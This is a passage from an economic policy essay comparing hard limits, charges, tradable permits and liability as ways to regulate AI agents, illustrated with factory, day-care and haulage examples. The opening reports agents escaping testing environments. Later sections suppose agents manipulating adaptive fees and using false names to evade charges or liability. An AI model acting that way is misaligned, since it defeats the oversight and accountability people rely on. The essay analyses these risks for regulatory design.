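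Courts may order restrictions rather than payment. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, OpenAI's agents escaped from testing environments. The state is asking for an order requiring safeguards.

Anthropic's September assessment offers an indirect comparison of the different rules, since the company's published figures on approvals and sandboxes do not come from a head-to-head test. The company says proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also checked its softer defences against the three main incidents and found that auto mode's filter would have blocked two, while the filters that guard its Fable 5 model against hacking would have blocked all three. This comparison covers harm in a few extreme cases but not the useful work that each defence would have stopped.

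A fuller test would give the same jobs, with some harmful instructions hidden among them, to agents that must request approval, agents confined by a fixed boundary and agents with graduated permissions. It would count finished jobs, harmful actions and minutes of human attention. Developers could run it with existing products. Liability is harder to test this way because it changes how companies invest over several years, so the evidence would have to come from comparing places with different laws.

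## When a hard limit is better than a charge, and when it is worse

A regulator who knew what every action was worth and how much harm it did could reach the same outcome with a limit or a charge. In practice, regulators have to guess. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does less damage when the guess about costs is wrong. The answer depends mainly on how steeply harm rises. His analysis assumes that the agents, which are firms, pay what they owe and that someone can measure what they do. Charges often fail because one of these assumptions is false.

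### A factory with uncertain costs

Suppose a factory produces 50 tonnes of waste a week, which it can clean or release into a river. Each tonne costs $2 more to clean than the one before. The regulator expects the 20th tonne to cost $40 and believes cleaning it prevents $40 of harm, so 20 tonnes is the best amount to clean. It can set a hard limit of 30 tonnes released a week, or charge $40 for every tonne released. If the regulator is right about the costs, the factory cleans 20 tonnes under either rule.

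Now suppose that every tonne costs $10 more to clean than the regulator expected. With the limit, the factory still cleans 20 tonnes. With the charge, it stops at 15, because cleaning more would cost over $40 a tonne. Cleaning the other five would have cost between $40 and $50 a tonne, so the factory saves about 5 × $45 = $225 in cleaning costs.

Whether this is good for society depends on how quickly the harm to the river rises with each extra tonne. If each extra tonne released does only $1 more harm than the one before, the five tonnes do between $40 and $45 of harm each, or $212.50 in total, and the charge is better by $12.50. If each extra tonne does $5 more harm, the total is $262.50, and the limit is better by $37.50. If costs are instead $10 lower than expected, the charge leads the factory to clean 25 tonnes, and the differences are the same.

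Economists call the cost of cleaning one more tonne the marginal cost, and the harm this prevents the marginal benefit. Let *c* be the rise in marginal cost with each tonne (2 in the example), *b* the fall in marginal benefit (1 or 5), and θ the surprise in costs (10). The charge changes the amount cleaned by θ/*c* tonnes. This adjustment to the true cost is worth θ²/2*c*, but it also moves the factory away from the planned amount, which costs *b*θ²/2*c*². Averaged over all possible surprises, the advantage of the charge is

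σ²/2*c* − *b*σ²/2*c*² = σ²(*c* − *b*)/2*c*²,

where σ² is the average squared surprise. If costs are equally likely to be $10 higher or lower than expected, σ² is 100, and the formula gives +12.5 for *b* = 1 and −37.5 for *b* = 5.

The charge is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and the limit is better when *b* is larger. More uncertainty about costs makes the choice more important but doesn't change which rule is better. The factory doesn't respond to uncertainty about the harm under either rule, so that uncertainty makes no difference unless costs and harm rise together. For example, if cleaning is most expensive in a drought, when the river is low and pollution does the most damage, a charge leads the factory to clean less then, which gives the limit an advantage.

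In the formula, marginal cost and marginal benefit are straight lines near the best amount. Weitzman accepts that practical matters such as enforcement and politics can outweigh the formula's result.

### Why steep harm favours a limit

With a charge, the agents choose how much to do, so if the regulator misjudges their costs, they will do too much or too little. This matters little if each action does about as much harm as the one before, because the regulator can set the charge equal to that harm. But some harms rise sharply past a threshold. Weitzman gives the example of the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. A server that can handle 200 calls a second may work perfectly at 190 and start refusing users at 210. A fee that results in an average of 190 calls a second would often let through too many.

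The need for the right amount can be even clearer in an emergency. Suppose a rescue needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a few aircraft is inefficient, because some airlines could spare them more cheaply than others. Weitzman still prefers this to offering a price and waiting to see how many planes arrive, since too few would be a disaster. He also points out that companies almost never use internal prices to run their own departments. If a factory runs short of one kind of ball bearing, everything that needs the bearing has to wait, so managers order a quantity.

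A charge is also risky when *c* is small, meaning that an agent's marginal cost hardly changes with the amount. If the marginal cost of cleaning rose by only 50 cents a tonne, a surprise of $10 would change the amount cleaned by 20 tonnes instead of five. In the earlier example of two agents, each agent also valued all its actions equally, so a badly set charge let through every action or none. Software that can repeat a task cheaply may often have a nearly constant marginal cost.

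### Many firms and many copies

Charges do better when there are many firms with different costs. Suppose ten factories are each expected to clean two tonnes, and their combined expected costs are the same as the single factory's. Harm rises steeply (*b* = 5), and each factory's costs are $10 higher or lower than expected, independently of the others. Under the charge, each factory cleans half a tonne more or less than planned. Factories with low costs do more of the work, which saves $25 on average. The differences also partly cancel out, so the total stays close to 20 tonnes and the average cost of missing that target is $6.25, compared with $62.50 for the single factory. On average, the charge is $18.75 better than ten separate limits.

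If all ten factories get the same surprise, the surprises don't cancel out, and the limits are $37.50 better, as they were with one factory. Weitzman expects costs to move together when firms are alike and use similar technology. Copies of one AI system may be alike in this way. If the same news makes an action more valuable to a thousand copies, all of them may decide at once that it is worth the charge. But copies that do different jobs for different owners are more independent, so a regulator can't tell from the number of copies how far their surprises will cancel out.

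### Permits that agents can trade

Tradable permits fix the total amount of an activity but let agents decide who does it. In the two-agent example, an action was worth 9 to A and 1 to B, so a cap of five actions each produced a total value of only 50. If the operator instead gives each agent five permits and lets them trade, B can sell all its permits to A for 4 each. A then takes all ten actions, for a total value of 90, and B earns 20. The result is as good as under the best charge, and the operator doesn't have to know what the actions are worth.

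When the ten factories' costs are independent and harm rises steeply, tradable permits are on average $22.50 better than ten separate limits, while the charge is $18.75 better. With permits, the factories with low costs still do more of the cleaning, but the total always stays at 20 tonnes.

Trading works less well when it matters where the activity happens. If one factory buys all the permits and releases its waste into a single small river, the total is unchanged but the harm is greater. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can be more efficient in such cases. When the benefits of cleaning two places are independent, tradable permits are never the best of the three rules (charges, fixed limits and tradable permits).

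### A fallback price above and below

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined permits with charges. Firms trade a fixed number of permits, but they can release more pollution than their permits allow if they pay a set penalty per tonne. The regulator also pays them a smaller set amount for each permit they don't use. No firm will pay more for a permit than the penalty or sell one for less than the regulator offers, so the permit price stays between the two. The rule works like a limit when the price is within that range and like a charge when the price reaches either end.

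Suppose a group of factories has the same total costs as the single factory, and their costs rise and fall together. The regulator issues permits for 30 tonnes, sets the penalty at $45 and pays $35 for each unused permit. If costs are $10 higher than expected, the factories clean 17.5 tonnes and pay the penalty on what they release beyond their permits. If costs are $10 lower, they clean 22.5 tonnes. The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones. The loss is how far, on average, each rule falls short of what a regulator with perfect information could achieve.

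| Rule | Tonnes cleaned, high costs | Tonnes cleaned, low costs | Loss if harm rises slowly (*b* = 1) | Loss if harm rises steeply (*b* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 20 | 20 | $16.70 | $7.10 |
| Charge of $40 | 15 | 25 | $4.20 | $44.60 |
| Permits with fallback prices | 17.5 | 22.5 | $1.00 | $4.00 |

The mixed rule is better than both simple rules here whether harm rises slowly or steeply, so the regulator did not need to know which in advance. If it did know, it could do better still by setting the fallback prices at about $43 and $37 for harm that rises slowly, or $47 and $33 for harm that rises steeply. The more steeply harm rises, the further apart the two prices should be, and the more the rule resembles a plain limit.

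A serious drawback of the upper price is that it lets the total exceed the limit. If costs turned out $40 higher than expected, the factories would clean only 2.5 tonnes and release 47.5. The excess may be acceptable for a river that recovers by the next summer, but not where passing the threshold does permanent damage. The lower price also costs public money.

### Agents that cannot pay for the harm they cause

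Liability is a charge that an agent pays only after harm has happened. In principle, a firm that must compensate its victims in full takes the right amount of care, because it bears the costs of both precautions and accidents. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability works better than direct rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

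Some injurers cannot pay the full amount they owe, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls them "judgment proof". A firm with $100,000 loses no more from an accident that does $900,000 of harm than from one that does $100,000, so it has no reason to take more care to prevent the larger accident.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) compares this weakness with the main weakness of regulation, which is that a uniform standard ignores differences between firms. Suppose an accident would do $100,000 of harm at one haulage firm and $900,000 at another, which carries chemicals. At either firm, spending $10,000 a year on precautions leaves a 10% chance of an accident, spending $20,000 leaves 5%, and so on.

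| Rule | Safer firm spends | Riskier firm spends | Precautions plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, both can pay in full | $10,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Liability, each has $400,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $85,000 |
| Best uniform standard | $22,400 | $22,400 | $89,400 |
| Liability, each has $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 |

The standard makes the safer firm spend too much and the riskier one too little. It is still far better than liability when both firms are poor, but slightly worse when each has $400,000. Shavell finds that using both is often best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which reduces overspending by safer firms, while the threat of a lawsuit leads riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. If firms have very little money or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to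 rely on the standard alone.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, lists other remedies, including requiring anyone who takes part in a risky activity to have a minimum level of assets, and extending liability to whoever has some control over the party that can't pay. Both could apply to AI agents. The bond that Tomašev and colleagues would require before a high-stakes task is a kind of minimum asset requirement. Making owners liable would help with agents that have no money of their own, but it would help less if the owner was a company with almost no assets.

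A firm needs fewer assets to pay a charge based on expected harm than to pay damages after an accident, because it pays the charge regularly, whether or not an accident happens. The riskier haulage firm would pay a charge of $90,000 a year if it spent $10,000 on precautions, and a charge of $30,000 if it spent $30,000. But someone has to estimate the risk in advance to set the charge, whereas a court can wait and see what happened. Waiting also saves work in years without accidents, but lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

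The type of liability matters when agents are easy to copy. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who has taken reasonable care pays nothing, and Shavell shows that this leads to too much of a risky activity even if everyone is careful. Suppose each copy of a well-tested agent earns its owner $3 a day and does $5 of expected harm. An owner who has met the standard of care has no reason to limit the number of copies. Under strict liability, the owner would pay for the harm regardless of care, so even the first copy would be unprofitable.

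### Harm that is hard to measure or trace

If victims can identify the injurer in only one case out of five, courts could multiply damages by five to make up for the other four, so an injurer who is identified after causing $10,000 of harm would pay $50,000. Shavell supports such increases in principle, but they can raise damages above what injurers are able to pay.

*Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985) considers pollution from many scattered sources, such as fertiliser from farms, which is hard to monitor and depends partly on chance. An authority that can't monitor each farm can instead charge every farm for the total pollution it measures in the river. Suppose ten farms share a river and each kilogram of fertiliser does $5 of harm. If every farm pays $5 for each kilogram in the water, a farm that releases one kilogram less saves $5, just as it would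 if the authority could charge it for its own releases. But the ten farms together pay $50 for each kilogram, and a careful farm pays as much as a careless one. This charge would be unreasonable for a million agents, because together they would pay a million times the cost of the harm.

A limit can be easier to check than a charge. A charge on the harm itself, like the damages for pricing agents, requires an estimate of the harm that a regulator may not have, so regulators often charge for something they can count, such as order messages. In Weitzman's example of an open-pit mine, nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a company may be unable to put a price on what an AI agent could do online, but it can check whether the connection is off. It still has to make that check, as the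 misconfigured tests at Anthropic's partner showed. The economist Robert Hahn points out that the standard results on both permits and taxes assume easy monitoring and enforcement, and that the capacity to monitor and enforce can change which instrument is best.

### A fine that parents treated as a price

A charge can also change what people think of an action. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied this in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then chose six centres at random to introduce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least ten minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. After 12 weeks, they dropped the fine without explanation,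 and the researchers counted for another four weeks.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine made them see the extra time as a service they could buy. Or they may have feared some unknown consequence, such as losing their place, until they learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. The second explanation doesn't assume that anyone's morals changed, and it fits the gradual rise in lateness over several weeks as parents tested the centres' reaction.

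The price of being late was also close to the going rate. Parents rarely came after 4.30 p.m., so they usually paid 10 shekels for up to half an hour, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. More lateness is not necessarily inefficient, since the parents may gain more than the teachers lose. But the money went to the owner, and the teachers who stayed late got nothing.

Other researchers have questioned the data. In 2005 the economics website Econlib quoted the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein as complaining that no one had checked the accuracy of the assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. A 2024 blog post, *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, quotes Nick Brown, who doubts that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children at each centre never seems to change. That reason is weak, since the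 paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre and does not claim that attendance was constant. Rubinstein's objection about the records is more serious, because the result depends entirely on them.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* by repeating the experiment with ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they recorded every family's lateness, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness again rose under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before. However, the same team ran both studies, and the second exists only as a short report.

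A French town, Asnières-sur-Seine, had the opposite experience after it began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and explained that lateness caused trouble for its staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it was backed by a hard limit, since the town could exclude children in extreme cases. The study had no control group, and the researchers can't tell which of these features mattered.

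Who receives the money may also matter. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. A fine paid to the partner had no effect on average, but people who cared about others became less likely to do the task, while more selfish people became more likely to. When the fine went to the experimenter, and so couldn't be seen as compensation, the people who cared about others did the task more often. People are therefore less likely to treat a fine as permission if the injured party doesn't receive it, but the injured party then goes without compensation.

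The effect depends on a sense of obligation or a fear of unstated consequences. A program that only maximises profit has no sense of obligation, but the people who choose its goals may have one.

### Agents that respond faster than the regulator

Weitzman's comparison of limits and charges applies to the time between one decision by the regulator and the next. He notes that if the regulator could adjust its rule continually and agents responded at once, the comparison would no longer matter, since the regulator could reach the best outcome with either rule. Slow agents give the regulator some of this freedom. If a factory needs a year to install new equipment, the regulator has months to notice that the charge is too low. In the flash crash of May 2010, trading programs acted so fast that regulators had only minutes. A limit already in place can restrain agents during those minutes when a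 charge is too low to do so.

The speed of correction also depends on who sets the rule. Weitzman imagines an agency that sets charges and a legislature that sets limits. The agency could change a charge more quickly, but it might also give in more easily to special interests. Both points would reverse if the agency set the limits and the legislature set the charges, as legislatures commonly do with taxes.

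An operator could let a program reset the charge every minute, but adaptive agents might then learn to influence it. Weitzman observes that firms have reason to mislead a planner about their costs under both limits and charges. Frequent resets give them more opportunities to do so. Suppose a service bases tomorrow's fee on today's traffic. An agent that plans 10,000 calls tomorrow saves $100 if making fewer calls today lowers the fee by one cent per call. A fee that changes rarely may be safer against such agents, even though it is often slightly wrong.

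### One agent under many names

An agent can use false names to get around many charges, as well as a cap per agent. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) studies charges that rise with the amount each firm pollutes. Such charges can follow rising harm better than a flat charge, but they raise total spending on cleanup because firms that face different prices don't divide the work in the cheapest way. They also let an agent pay less by using false names. If an agent's first ten actions cost $1 each and the next ten cost $2 each, 20 actions cost $30 under one name and $20 when split evenly between two.

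Penalties that depend on an agent's record fail in the same way. In the production experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a firm got only a warning the first time it was detected, so a firm that could return under a new name after every warning would never have paid a fine. Liability fails if the agent did the harm under a name that has no money and whose owner can't be found. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the agent has created it deliberately.

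A flat charge or deposit on each action avoids all this, and so do permits if the regulator sells them. If the regulator gives them away in equal shares, an agent with two names takes part of the other agents' shares. With ten permits and two agents, each gets five, but if one registers twice, it gets six or seven and the other gets three or four. The limit on the total still holds, so the false name moves value from one agent to another without adding to the harm.

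Under Segerson's approach to scattered pollution, everyone pays for the total, so each extra name brings another full bill. Unusually, this gives agents a reason to register as few names as possible, or none. The authority then has to find the agents that never registered. Tying every agent to a verified legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would help with all of these rules, but someone would also have to check that a thousand owners were not empty companies with the same person behind them.
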